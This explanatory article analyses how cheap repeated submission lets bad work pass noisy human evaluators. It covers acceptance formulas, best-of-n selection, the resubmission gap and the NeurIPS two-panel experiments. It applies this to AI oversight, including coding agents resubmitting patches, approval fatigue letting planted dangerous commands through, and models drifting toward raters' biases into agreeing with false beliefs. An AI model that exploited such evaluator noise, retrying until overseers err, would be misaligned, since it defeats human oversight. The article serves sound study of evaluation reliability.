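# How Repeated Submission Exploits Noisy Human Evaluators of AI Work

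## What happens when a judge makes random errors and attempts are cheap

Repeated submission means resubmitting rejected work to a judge, changed or unchanged, until the judge accepts it. It works whenever the judge's errors are partly random. A judge who rejects a bad piece of work on Monday may accept it on Thursday, and a colleague might have accepted it the first time. Peer review of scientific papers has long had this problem. AI makes it more pressing because an AI system can produce the tenth version of a program or a report almost as easily as the first.

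Take a reviewer who wrongly accepts a bad piece of work 10% of the time. The work has a 90% chance of failing on its first attempt. The chance that it fails twice is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that it fails ten times running is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. In the other 65% of cases the reviewer has accepted it at least once. The reviewer did not get any worse along the way; the work simply had ten chances to catch a mistake. In general, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

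1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a wrong acceptance on a single attempt and n is the number of attempts. With p at 10%, the total passes one half on the seventh attempt and 90% on the twenty-second. A reviewer ten times as careful, with p at 1%, still reaches 63% after a hundred attempts (own calculations from the formula).

The *generator* produces the work and is usually an AI system or a person using one. The *evaluator* accepts or rejects the work, and may be a person, a program or a *panel*, which is a group of reviewers who reach one joint verdict. An *attempt* is one submission that receives one verdict. The *acceptance bar* is the score above which the evaluator accepts work. A *false acceptance* happens when work scores above the bar but its quality is below the level the bar is meant to enforce.

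### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that errors on different attempts are independent and that the evaluator does not remember earlier attempts, so past rejections do not count against the work.

*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) contains a model with these two properties for n = 2. An author whose paper a journal has rejected may pay to challenge the decision. The journal then draws a fresh evaluation, as if from a second referee, and ignores the first. The chance of acceptance, p, is the same both times, so an author who always challenges is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 19% for the 10% reviewer. Ignoring the first evaluation keeps the algebra simple, though it may be wasteful, as the paper acknowledges.

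An editor could instead keep every review. A *pooled verdict* is one decision based on all the reviews that a work and its variants have ever received. Under that rule, a tenth attempt adds one review to the nine already on file, which mostly removes the advantage of resubmitting until a review happens to be favorable. Someone has to maintain that file. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes even rejected papers public at the end of review, with their authors' names, which leaves a record that a later evaluator could consult. Another approach is to limit n, the number of attempts.

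The 10% is not a fixed property of the reviewer either. It depends on how far the work falls short. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models an editor who sees a paper's true quality blurred by a random error. With no error the outcome is a clean step: everything above the bar gets in and everything below stays out. With a small error the step softens into an S-shaped curve, and the chance of acceptance is approximately

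1 − Φ((b − q)/σ)

where q is the quality of the work, b is the acceptance bar, σ is the typical size of the error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Our 10% reviewer corresponds to work about 1.3σ below the bar. Work only 1σ below gets in 16% of the time on one attempt and 82% of the time within ten. Work 3σ below gets in about once in 740 attempts, and ten attempts lift that only to 1.3% (own calculations, assuming independent attempts). So cheap retries mostly help near misses. Plain rubbish needs a very noisy evaluator or a very large n.

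### Noise and shared bias

Human judges can be inconsistent as well as biased. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes two doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses, and one doctor who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. The same authors' newspaper essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), explains the difference with a bathroom scale, which is biased if it reads too high on average and noisy if it shows a new weight each time the same person steps on it. A cheap scale is probably both biased and noisy.

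For repeated submission, *noise* is error that would differ if another evaluator, or the same one on another day, judged the same work. *Shared bias* is error that most evaluators make in the same direction, so asking more of them does not remove it. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) point out in *Precision in the Face of Noise* that a psychological bias, such as a personal prejudice, counts as statistical bias if it is widely shared and as noise if it differs from person to person. If half of a company's recruiters favour men and the other half favour women, the company has no overall bias but still makes many bad hires.

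Bias and noise of equal size do equal damage to a single verdict, since the usual measure, mean squared error, equals bias² + noise². Their effects differ over many attempts. Unchanged work gains from noise with every resubmission, but it gains nothing further from shared bias, which pushes the score the same way on the tenth attempt as on the first.

Noise has several sources. Some judges are more severe in general than others, which Wahid and colleagues call level noise. Judges also differ in which types of case they treat harshly or leniently. This is pattern noise, which Kahneman and colleagues describe as "usually the largest" source. The same judge's decisions also vary from day to day with mood, fatigue and even the weather. Wahid and colleagues count this occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

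Human judgments can vary widely. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. The same person's judgments also vary. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, reports that when software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that about three quarters of the score in an employee rating is noise of some kind.

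The value of a second attempt depends on who judges it. The same evaluator's judgment varies only from day to day, but a new evaluator may also differ in severity and taste. Suppose that half of all reviewers never accept a certain kind of bad work and the other half accept it 20% of the time, which averages to the same 10% as before. If each of ten attempts goes to a reviewer picked afresh, the work gets in 65% of the time. If all ten go to one reviewer, it gets in only 45% of the time, because half of reviewers will reject it every time (own calculation). The simple formula therefore overstates the danger when one person with settled views does all the judging.

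Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated the split using about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They modelled each score as the sum of a part common to all reviewers of the paper, an offset for the reviewer's severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so severity accounts for about 9% of the total and the other two parts for roughly 46% each. Each reviewer scored a given paper only once, so the opinion term combines the reviewer's lasting tastes with their mood that day.

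From here on, *quality* means the common part of a judgment, the part that independent evaluators share. It measures how much evaluators agree, which need not mean they are correct. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by the length of the reference list. The committees would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Measured quality therefore includes any bias the evaluators share, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal it.

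Noise is much easier to measure than bias. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where you can see how widely the bullet holes scatter but not how close they are to the bull's-eye. Similarly, researchers can measure noise by giving the same works to two independent panels and correlating their scores. This *panel correlation* is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if the scores are pure chance. For the 2014 NeurIPS committees, it was 0.55.

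### Three kinds of repeated submission

A generator may resubmit the same work. The formula describes this case, in which only the evaluator's error changes between attempts. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models authors who know how good their papers are and resubmit each one until a conference accepts it. In this model, every submitted paper eventually gets in, although each round rejects many.

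A generator may also submit versions of differing quality. *Best-of-n* means making n versions and keeping the one that an evaluator accepts or scores highest. This can improve the result, because the evaluator is more likely to favor better versions. *Precision* is the share of accepted work that deserved acceptance. Suppose one version in ten is good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good versions and 10% of bad ones. It then accepts equal numbers of good and bad versions on average, so precision is 50%. More attempts raise the chance that some version is accepted, but precision stays at 50% whether the first acceptance comes on attempt two or attempt twenty, as long as every version is a fresh draw from the same mixture (own calculation). If a generator rarely produces good work, precision is low from the first attempt.

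Picking the top-scoring item from a set is harder for an evaluator than giving a yes or no. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI models as judges of research done by AI agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to find the one verified piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with a single alternative. Noise alone would produce such a drop, because each extra alternative is another chance for a flawed version to get the top score by mistake.

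The remaining possibility is that the generator varies the work until it meets a shared bias. The formula does not describe this kind of search. Once a feature succeeds by appealing to that bias, it will keep winning over most other evaluators too, so a second opinion would not correct the error. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any process that keeps what people like and drops what they dislike will drift towards their shared biases. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives an idea of the result, although the study did not test human raters. Models trained for warmth were more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief, and their error rate rose by 11 percentage points when users stated such beliefs.

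Shared bias also does more harm than random error to systems that learn from human judgments. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted the simulated human ratings used to train a system that combines several judges' scores. The system tolerated some random noise, but systematic distortions reduced its performance more, especially when raters used only a narrow part of the scale. At 50% contamination, R² (the share of the variation in preferences the system explained) fell below 0.40.

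### Where people oversee AI in this way

A coding agent can revise and resubmit a patch until a maintainer merges it, and maintainers' judgments are noisy. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers approved only about 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They reviewed these patches without their usual automated tests.

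When human ratings steer a model's training, the model produces many answers and the training strengthens whatever the raters preferred. The closest evidence on such raters comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which participants grew more confident in answers from an older version of GPT-4 after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

In scientific publishing, ICLR complains that AI systems now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify the claims in them, and reviewing each one takes up a panel's time.

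When an AI agent asks permission before it runs commands, each request is an attempt, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows. In the company's own test of its coding agent, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With p at 86%, a bad request usually succeeds on the first attempt, and since most testers made the same mistake, this is closer to shared bias than to random error. The result also breaks the no-memory assumption, because a long history of requests made the testers more lenient and so made later bad requests more likely to pass.

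The best measurements of noise come from conference review, because organisers have sent randomly chosen papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes one such experiment, in which the organisers did not tell either committee that a second one existed. These measurements may not transfer to the oversight of AI, because verdicts on papers depend partly on significance, which ICLR calls "entirely subjective", while a person approving a patch or a command mostly judges whether it is correct and safe.

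## What the mathematics says about repeated attempts

A user needs to know how likely an evaluator is to eventually accept bad work. Because evaluators also accept good work, the user also has to decide how far to trust a result that an evaluator accepted after several tries.

### Accepting or rejecting

Suppose a share a of a generator's attempts at a task is good, and the evaluator accepts good work with probability T and bad work with probability F. Good work that passes then makes up aT of all attempts, and bad work that passes makes up (1 − a)F. By Bayes' rule, the precision of accepted work is

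aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is good by T/F, which is nine when T is 90% and F is 10%. Precision is then 90% for a generator whose attempts are good half the time, but 8% for one whose attempts are good only one time in a hundred (own calculation).

The formula for precision does not include the number of attempts, so precision stays at 50% for a generator that is good one time in ten. Its chance of ending up with accepted bad work still rises from 9% on one attempt to 43% within ten, and its chance of ending up with good work rises equally (own calculation). *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that retries cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit, whatever the budget. If 60% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, no number of retries will bring it level with a strong model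 that is right 70% of the time on its first try.

A better evaluator raises the ceiling, mainly by accepting bad work less often. For the generator that is good one time in ten, cutting F from 10% to 1% raises precision from 50% to 91%, while raising T from 90% to 100% raises it only to 53% (own calculation). At F = 0 the ceiling disappears. A program that checks mathematical proofs has an F close to zero, and if it wrongly rejects a good proof, the generator can try again.

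All this holds for one task at a time. Now take a batch in which half the tasks are easy for the generator, so that half its attempts are good, and the other half are hard, so that one attempt in fifty is good. The evaluator is the same as before. Most easy tasks get an acceptance within a few attempts and drop out. The hard ones stay behind, and most of the acceptances they eventually get are errors (own calculation):

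| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Precision of all accepted answers | Precision of answers first accepted on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 71% | 66% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 96% | 54% | 16% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics problems that language models attempt repeatedly to produce training data. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic verifier had passed one answer and failed another. Human experts re-checked a sample of the passed answers and judged 28% wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two AI judges found fewer errors, but they also found more as the number of attempts rose.

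In their explanation, Rao and colleagues assume a verifier that passes every good answer and a share ε of bad ones. If one answer in N passes on a given problem, the formula above simplifies to (N − 1)ε/(1 − ε), the share of passing answers that are bad. With ε at 10%, that share is 11% when one in two answers passes and 44% when one in five does. It reaches 100% when one in ten passes, because bad answers alone would produce that many passes (own calculation).

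So it can be better to stop early even if more attempts would take no time or money. Suppose the harm from a false acceptance equals the benefit from a good result. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if more than half of the acceptances it adds are good. In the batch above, that is true of the third attempt (59%) but not the fourth (48%). In the coding experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

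### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators give scores, and the generator keeps the version that scores highest. Suppose each score is quality plus noise, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the correlation between score and quality is 0.75. This is close to the value implied by the 2014 NeurIPS committees, whose scores had a correlation of 0.55 with each other. Two independent panels have only quality in common, so the correlation between their scores is the square of the correlation between one panel's scores and quality. The square root of 0.55 gives a correlation with quality of 0.74.

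The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.75 between score and quality, the highest-scoring of ten versions has an expected quality 0.75 × 1.54, or 1.15, standard deviations above average. These are standard deviations of quality, which are smaller than those of scores because scores vary more. In standard deviations of score, the version's average lead is 1.54, of which 0.87 reflects quality and the other 0.67, or 44%, is luck (own calculation).

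Each further version adds less. A hundred versions bring expected quality to 1.88, and a thousand bring it to 2.43. Quality rises even more slowly when the judge is noisier. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models peer review with a single full review that correlates only about 0.54 with quality. With that judge, the expected quality of the top-rated of ten versions is 0.83 above average, and reaching 1.15 takes about 38 versions (own calculations).

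The real gain from picking the best of ten versions depends on how much they differ in quality. If all ten are equally good, the winner still scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, but the whole gain is noise. Versions that come from one AI system and one prompt may be close to this case. A correlation measured across a whole field of papers would then overstate the judge's accuracy on these versions, since papers differ more than drafts of one paper do. If the ten versions vary half as much as the field, the same judge's correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.49, and the expected gain drops by two thirds, from 1.15 to 0.38 of the field's standard deviations (own calculation).

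*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave the effect its name, shows that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error of one standard deviation, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. With thirty options, it is about 2.04 (own calculation).

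Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but by less than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the simulated figure from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21, even though the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time.

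That last figure also supports using best-of-n, because a chooser who is right 92% of the time is choosing well, even if they expect too much of the version they chose. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, and that the decision itself can be sound. In the example with ten versions, the winner's expected quality is 1.15 standard deviations above average, a real improvement over a version picked at random. Someone who only wants a better draft should take the winner. The mistake is to treat the winning score as a measurement of quality, for instance by comparing it with a fixed acceptance bar.

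Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates pulled further. For the judge above, this multiplies the winner's lead over the average by 0.56, the square of 0.75, reducing it from 1.54 to 0.87. The factor is the same however many rivals the winner beat. The adjustment can also change the winner if some scores are noisier than others. A lead of 2.0 from a judge whose factor is 0.25 shrinks to 0.5, while a lead of 1.0 from a judge whose factor is 0.75 shrinks only to 0.75 (own calculation).

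This correction fails if the ten scores belong to one unchanged piece of work and the evaluator sees only the best of them. In ten independent readings, the highest score for a work of exactly average quality will be about 1.02 above average on the same scale, and after the correction the work still looks 0.57 better than it is (own calculation). The evaluator could have detected this from the nine missing scores. With ten different versions, the other nine scores carry no information about the quality of the top-scoring version, so the evaluator loses nothing when the generator discards them.

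Automated search can build up the same error over time. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) studied searches in which a language model edits a program and keeps each edit that scores better. Some searches store the current version's score and compare each new version with it. The stored score is then the highest so far in a series of partly lucky scores, so it can only go up. In one exploratory run, it overstated true quality by up to three times the gain from a larger test sample. Yet in Li's simulations, searches that stored scores did better at every budget than those that re-scored both versions each time, so a search can choose well even when its stored score is inflated.

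### Thin and heavy tails

Best-of-n works this well only if very large errors are very rare. A version with an extremely high score may be good work with a large error in its favor, or poor work with a slightly larger error. The user wants to know how much more likely the first explanation is.

Suppose the good version of a piece of work is one point better than the poor version, and the score is ten points above the poor version's quality. The evaluator's error is then nine points if the work is good and ten if it is poor. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one point, the smaller error is about 13,000 times as likely, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the work is good. For a score five points above the poor version's quality, the ratio is about 90. Under Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, whose tails thin out more slowly, the ratio stays at about 4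 however high the score goes. Under noise with still heavier tails, the ratio falls towards 1 as the score rises. For example, if the probability of an error shrinks with the fourth power of its size, the ratio is 2.4 at five points, 1.5 at ten and 1.04 at a hundred (own calculations).

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved the general result for quality that has an upper limit and noise that does not depend on quality. As n grows, the quality of the version that best-of-n selects approaches the upper limit under normal noise and levels off below it under Laplace noise. Under heavy-tailed noise, the selected version eventually becomes no better than one picked at random, typically after its quality has risen to a peak at some n.

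The proof rests on a formula for the expected quality of the winner,

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where u is a version's rank by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and Q(u) is the average quality at that rank. As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ piles up near u = 1. With 64 versions, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time (own calculation). A test of how well an evaluator judges typical work therefore reveals little about how it will perform in a large best-of-n.

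Human reviewers use scales with a top mark, so their errors cannot be arbitrarily large. They can still have lapses, however, and a rare lapse does the work of a heavy tail. Let one attempt in ten be good, and let good work be one standard deviation of noise better than bad work. The table compares purely normal noise with a judge who also, 1% of the time, waves through whatever is on the desk (own calculation):

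| Acceptance bar, in standard deviations above the bad work's quality | Precision, normal noise | Average attempts to an acceptance, normal noise | Precision with 1% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 28 | 36% |
| 3 | 65% | 286 | 24% |
| 4 | 83% | about 6,100 | 11% |

When an evaluator's errors are normally distributed, a strict bar and a generator that keeps submitting produce better work, and it helps if attempts take little effort. But if the evaluator has occasional lapses, raising the bar eventually makes the accepted work worse, because almost everything that passes does so through a lapse, and lapses are equally likely for good and bad work.

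El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when people optimize a measure instead of the goal behind it, the tail of the discrepancy between the two determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how the discrepancy relates to the goal. In one of its examples, the discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is least met, and a lighter tail makes the outcome worse.

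Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n selection can do worse than random choice, even with normally distributed noise, if the noise is largest for poor work. Extreme scores then come mostly from the work that the evaluator judges most erratically. In one such simulation, adding more versions made the result worse even though the scorer ranked answers correctly 83% of the time. Human reviewers who find muddled papers hard to read might also score them more erratically, though nobody seems to have measured this.

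In practice such failures look uncommon, at least for moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 AI scorers on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of scorer and task set, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than the average answer. The six exceptions all came from one set of programming tasks. In one, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. A scorer's overall accuracy in ranking answers was almost as good a predictor of where limiting n would help as a measure based only on its top scores. These results don't show what happens at n = 1,000, because each question had only 32 answers.

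The amount of human judgment used to train a scorer also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, some of them noisy, and used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain in quality, measured by a reference scorer, grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

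### When authors choose whether to resubmit

So far the generator has kept submitting automatically. A human author considers whether another try is worth the wait, and an evaluator can use that. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, by Zhang, Yu, Schoenebeck and Kempe, models this decision as a game. A prestigious conference first announces its acceptance bar. An author who knows the paper's quality then chooses, in each round, between the conference and a lesser outlet that accepts everything, such as a preprint archive. Publication is worth 1 to the author at the lesser outlet and V > 1 at the conference. Each round of delay multiplies either value by η, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient authors.

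If the conference accepts the paper with probability P in each round, an author who resubmits until it gets in can expect a value of

VP / (1 − η(1 − P))

This is more than the guaranteed value of 1 whenever P is greater than (1 − η)/(V − η). With V = 5 and η = 0.7, which the paper uses in many of its plots, the cutoff is 7%. Authors will therefore keep submitting a paper even if the conference rejects it up to 93% of the time. They already know its quality, so they learn nothing from a rejection and make the same decision again. They resubmit any paper above the cutoff until it is accepted and never submit those below it.

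The worst paper that gets in is therefore worse than the bar suggests. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the *resubmission gap*. With one review per round and normal noise of size σ, it equals

σ × Φ⁻¹((V − 1)/(V − η))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. In the example the gap is 1.48σ. A conference that sets its bar exactly at the quality it wants will end up with papers as much as 1.48σ below that. To get what it wants, it has to set the bar 1.48σ higher and turn away many papers that deserve a place, some of them many times over.

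The gap widens when the conference is more prestigious, authors are more patient or reviews are noisier. Doubling the conference's value to 10 widens the gap from 1.48σ to 1.85σ. Raising authors' patience, η, from 0.7 to 0.9 instead widens it to 1.97σ. The gap is also proportional to σ, so doubling the noise in reviews doubles the gap (own calculations from the formula). If the conference is worth less than twice the lesser outlet and authors are impatient, the gap can even be negative, and the conference must then set its bar below its target to attract the papers it wants.

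Zhang and colleagues also fitted a version of the model to ICLR 2020 review scores, with three reviews per paper and four levels of quality. To keep out every paper at the second-lowest level, which has a quality of −0.41, the conference needed an acceptance bar of −0.24. When they made half of the review signals random, the required bar rose to −0.11.

Accepting all these papers the first time would not end the repeated submissions, even though the papers will get in eventually. In the formula, the size of the gap does not depend on where the bar is, so lowering the bar lowers the floor by the same amount. Authors then submit weaker papers, which go through the same rounds of rejection. Reviewing in this model works mostly because delay and uncertainty deter authors from submitting weak papers, so the conference never has to spot those papers itself.

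This is a problem when the author is a program or a person using one. A generator that gets its verdict in minutes loses almost nothing by waiting, so η is close to 1. At η = 0.99 and V = 5 the gap is 2.81σ, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. It grows much faster with heavy-tailed noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the gap at η = 0.99 is 4.3σ (own calculations). A bar that high would reject nearly all good work on any single attempt.

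Resubmissions can also make reviewing noisier. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community in which language models take part. By the tenth year, resubmission had multiplied the number of submissions by about 2.8. Stricter acceptance led to longer chains of attempts.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how such a load affects scores. In the model, reviewers properly check as many submissions as they have time for and judge the rest on impressions. Suppose they can check half, and their scores correlate at 0.75 with a paper's true value. If submissions double and reviewing time stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.60 (own calculation from the paper's formula). By the reasoning above, noisier scores widen the resubmission gap and so lead to even more submissions.

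Real authors do not know exactly how good their papers are, and they differ in patience. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated authors who judge their own papers only as accurately as a reviewer does. In a version fitted to ICLR, a well-chosen bar still gave the conference at least 94% of the best achievable quality, but with up to 1.8 times the reviewing effort. The model accounts for the delay from each submission but not for any fee or labour, which is realistic for an AI system but less so for a person.

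### Judges who repeat their mistakes

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent across attempts, which fails when the same reviewer judges the work again. Let c be the share of the noise variance that comes from errors repeated on every attempt. Work with a 10% chance of being accepted on its first attempt then has a 65% chance of being accepted within ten attempts if c is 0, 40% if c is 0.5 and 21% if c is 0.9 (own calculations, assuming normal noise).

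A rejection is also informative in this case. With c at 0.5, the chance of acceptance falls from 10% on the first attempt to 7.5% after one rejection and 2.8% after nine (own calculation). Authors who understood this would turn to the lesser outlet sooner than those in the model, who face the same odds in every round.

At c = 1, the chance of acceptance stays at 10% however many times the generator resubmits the work. A fixed set of software tests usually behaves this way because it gives the same program the same result on every run. To get a different result, the generator has to change the program or find a different evaluator.

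## Experiments that sent the same papers to two panels

Measuring how often a different panel would reach a different verdict requires sending the same work to two panels that decide separately. The NeurIPS organisers did this in both 2014 and 2021 with about a tenth of that year's submissions, chosen at random.

### How the organisers kept the panels apart

In 2014 the conference received 1,678 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme, chose 170 of them for double review. They split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee reviews for a batch of papers, by hand so that both groups covered every subject. At least three reviewers read each paper. The reviewers did not know which papers had a second panel, but the area chairs did, and so did the authors, who had to answer two sets of reviews. The panels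 accepted about 26% of these papers, compared with 23% of the rest. Some area chairs may have slightly favoured the duplicated papers, though chance could easily produce a gap that large.

The 2021 organisers hid the experiment better. For each chosen paper, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between two copies of the paper. The two area chairs reported to different senior colleagues, and a reviewer added late to one copy could not review the other. Only the authors were told about the experiment, just before they received their reviews.

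Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 duplicated papers whose authors had responded only to the panel with the higher scores. This could make the two panels more likely to disagree, but at most six of the 203 disagreements can involve these papers, because the conference accepted only two of the 50 and rejected only four of the 203. It is harder to rule out that authors put less effort into duplicated papers in general, since panels accepted 22.7% of those papers and 25.8% of the others.

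### The counts and how to read them

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only the first panel accepted | 21 | 107 |
| Only the second panel accepted | 22 | 96 |
| Both panels rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The 2021 panels disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. The 77% agreement overstates how reliable reviewing is, because NeurIPS rejects most papers and two panels choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would still agree on 65%. The real panels disagreed about a third less often than random panels would. The 23% also counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, the panels disagreed on 26.6% of papers, close to the 25.9% of 2014 (own calculation).

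Each panel rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This sounds much worse than the first figure, but both describe the same 203 papers. The two panels made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 cases (50.6%) the other panel had rejected the paper. In the 2014 experiment, the share was 43 of 87 (49.4%). Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, warns that 50.6% also appears in accounts of the 2014 experiment, but there it is the share of acceptances on which the other panel agreed.

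One panel's decision still helped predict the other's. A paper that one panel accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 14.9% for a paper that one panel rejected.

The 14.9% is a poor substitute for p in the formula for repeated attempts, because it averages over papers with very different prospects. Some were near misses, and others were so weak that their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Leaving out the withdrawn papers raises the figure to 18.0%, close to the 17.6% of 2014 (own calculation). The 14.9% is also not a rate of false acceptance, since some of the rejected papers may have deserved a place.

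Sending the same papers to two panels directly measures how much a second attempt helps. A single panel accepted 22.7% of the 882 papers on average, and at least one of the two accepted 302, or 34%. If every paper had the same 22.7% chance each time, two attempts would have got 40% of them in. In 2014, at least one panel accepted 39% of papers, compared with the 46% expected if every paper had the same chance each time (own calculations). The second attempt helped less than it would have if all papers had equal chances, because papers differ in quality and one that has failed once is more likely than average to be weak.

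NeurIPS applied a best-of-two rule to these papers, accepting any that either panel wanted to accept unless the other panel had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. In 2021 this exception applied to only four papers. Authors seem to have valued the extra chance, since the withdrawal rate after the first reviews came out was 45% higher among ordinary papers than among duplicated ones.

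### What the panels disagreed about

Afterwards, the 2021 organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other panel's reviews and asked what had happened. Respondents called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of answers, stood by their own panel's decision in 45%, and thought the other panel had been right in 7%. These percentages are rough, because the answers covered 99 of the 203 papers and both panels replied for only 18.

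The decision forms also suggest that many of these papers were near the acceptance threshold. Area chairs could mark acceptances they would give up or rejections they would reverse. If split decisions count as agreement when at least one area chair had marked their decision this way, disagreement drops from 23% to 16%.

Even so, for 24 papers each panel was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one panel found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that already contained the result. These oversights matter more than differences of taste when a generator resubmits work, because the next panel may miss a real error.

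### Scores agree more within a panel than between panels

The correlation between the two panels' average scores was 0.55 in 2014, with a standard error of 0.065. In 2021 it was 0.575 before author responses and discussion among reviewers, and 0.586 after, so these barely changed it.

A correlation of 0.586 is enough to explain how often the 2021 panels accepted the same papers. If two panels' scores follow bell curves with that correlation, and each panel accepts its top 22.7%, each will accept 51% of the other's choices (own calculation). The 2021 panels accepted 49% of each other's choices.

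The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 reviews imply a higher correlation. After removing each reviewer's general severity, about half of the remaining variance is personal opinion, so two reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.5. Averaging cancels much of the opinion, so the average scores of two independent groups of three should correlate at about 0.75 (own calculation). In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, Cortes and Lawrence found that two panels should agree on just over 60% of acceptances, while the real panels agreed on about half.

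With only 166 papers, that shortfall could be due to chance, but this explanation is less convincing because the 2021 experiment was five times as large and gave the same result. Another possible explanation is that reviewers on the same panel influence one another, since they read one another's reviews and discuss the paper before settling their scores. Some of their agreement may then be specific to that panel, and a new panel would form a different view. If so, a conference that estimates its noise from the spread of scores within each panel will underestimate it.

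### Stricter bars

In 2021, the two sets of NeurIPS panels largely disagreed about which papers were the very best. NeurIPS gives a small share of accepted papers a talk and the rest a poster. One set of panels picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened at other acceptance bars, using the area chairs' marks for decisions that could go either way:

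| Papers that get in | Acceptance rate | Share that the other panel would turn down | Improvement on a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks | 3.1% | 89% | 8% |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 25% |
| As the panels decided | 22.7% | 51% | 35% |
| Strongest rejections added | 34.4% | 43% | 35% |

The third column would rise with a stricter bar even if reviewers were equally accurate at every level, because the fewer papers a panel picks, the fewer it will have in common with another panel. The last column allows for some of this by comparing each result with a lottery at the same acceptance rate. Under a lottery, the two lists of talks would have shared about one paper. If talks had depended only on scores with a correlation of 0.586, the lists would have shared about seven (own calculations). They actually shared three, and with numbers this small the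 shortfall from seven could be partly luck. Picking talks is also plausibly more subjective, since area chairs and organisers considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience as well as its scores.

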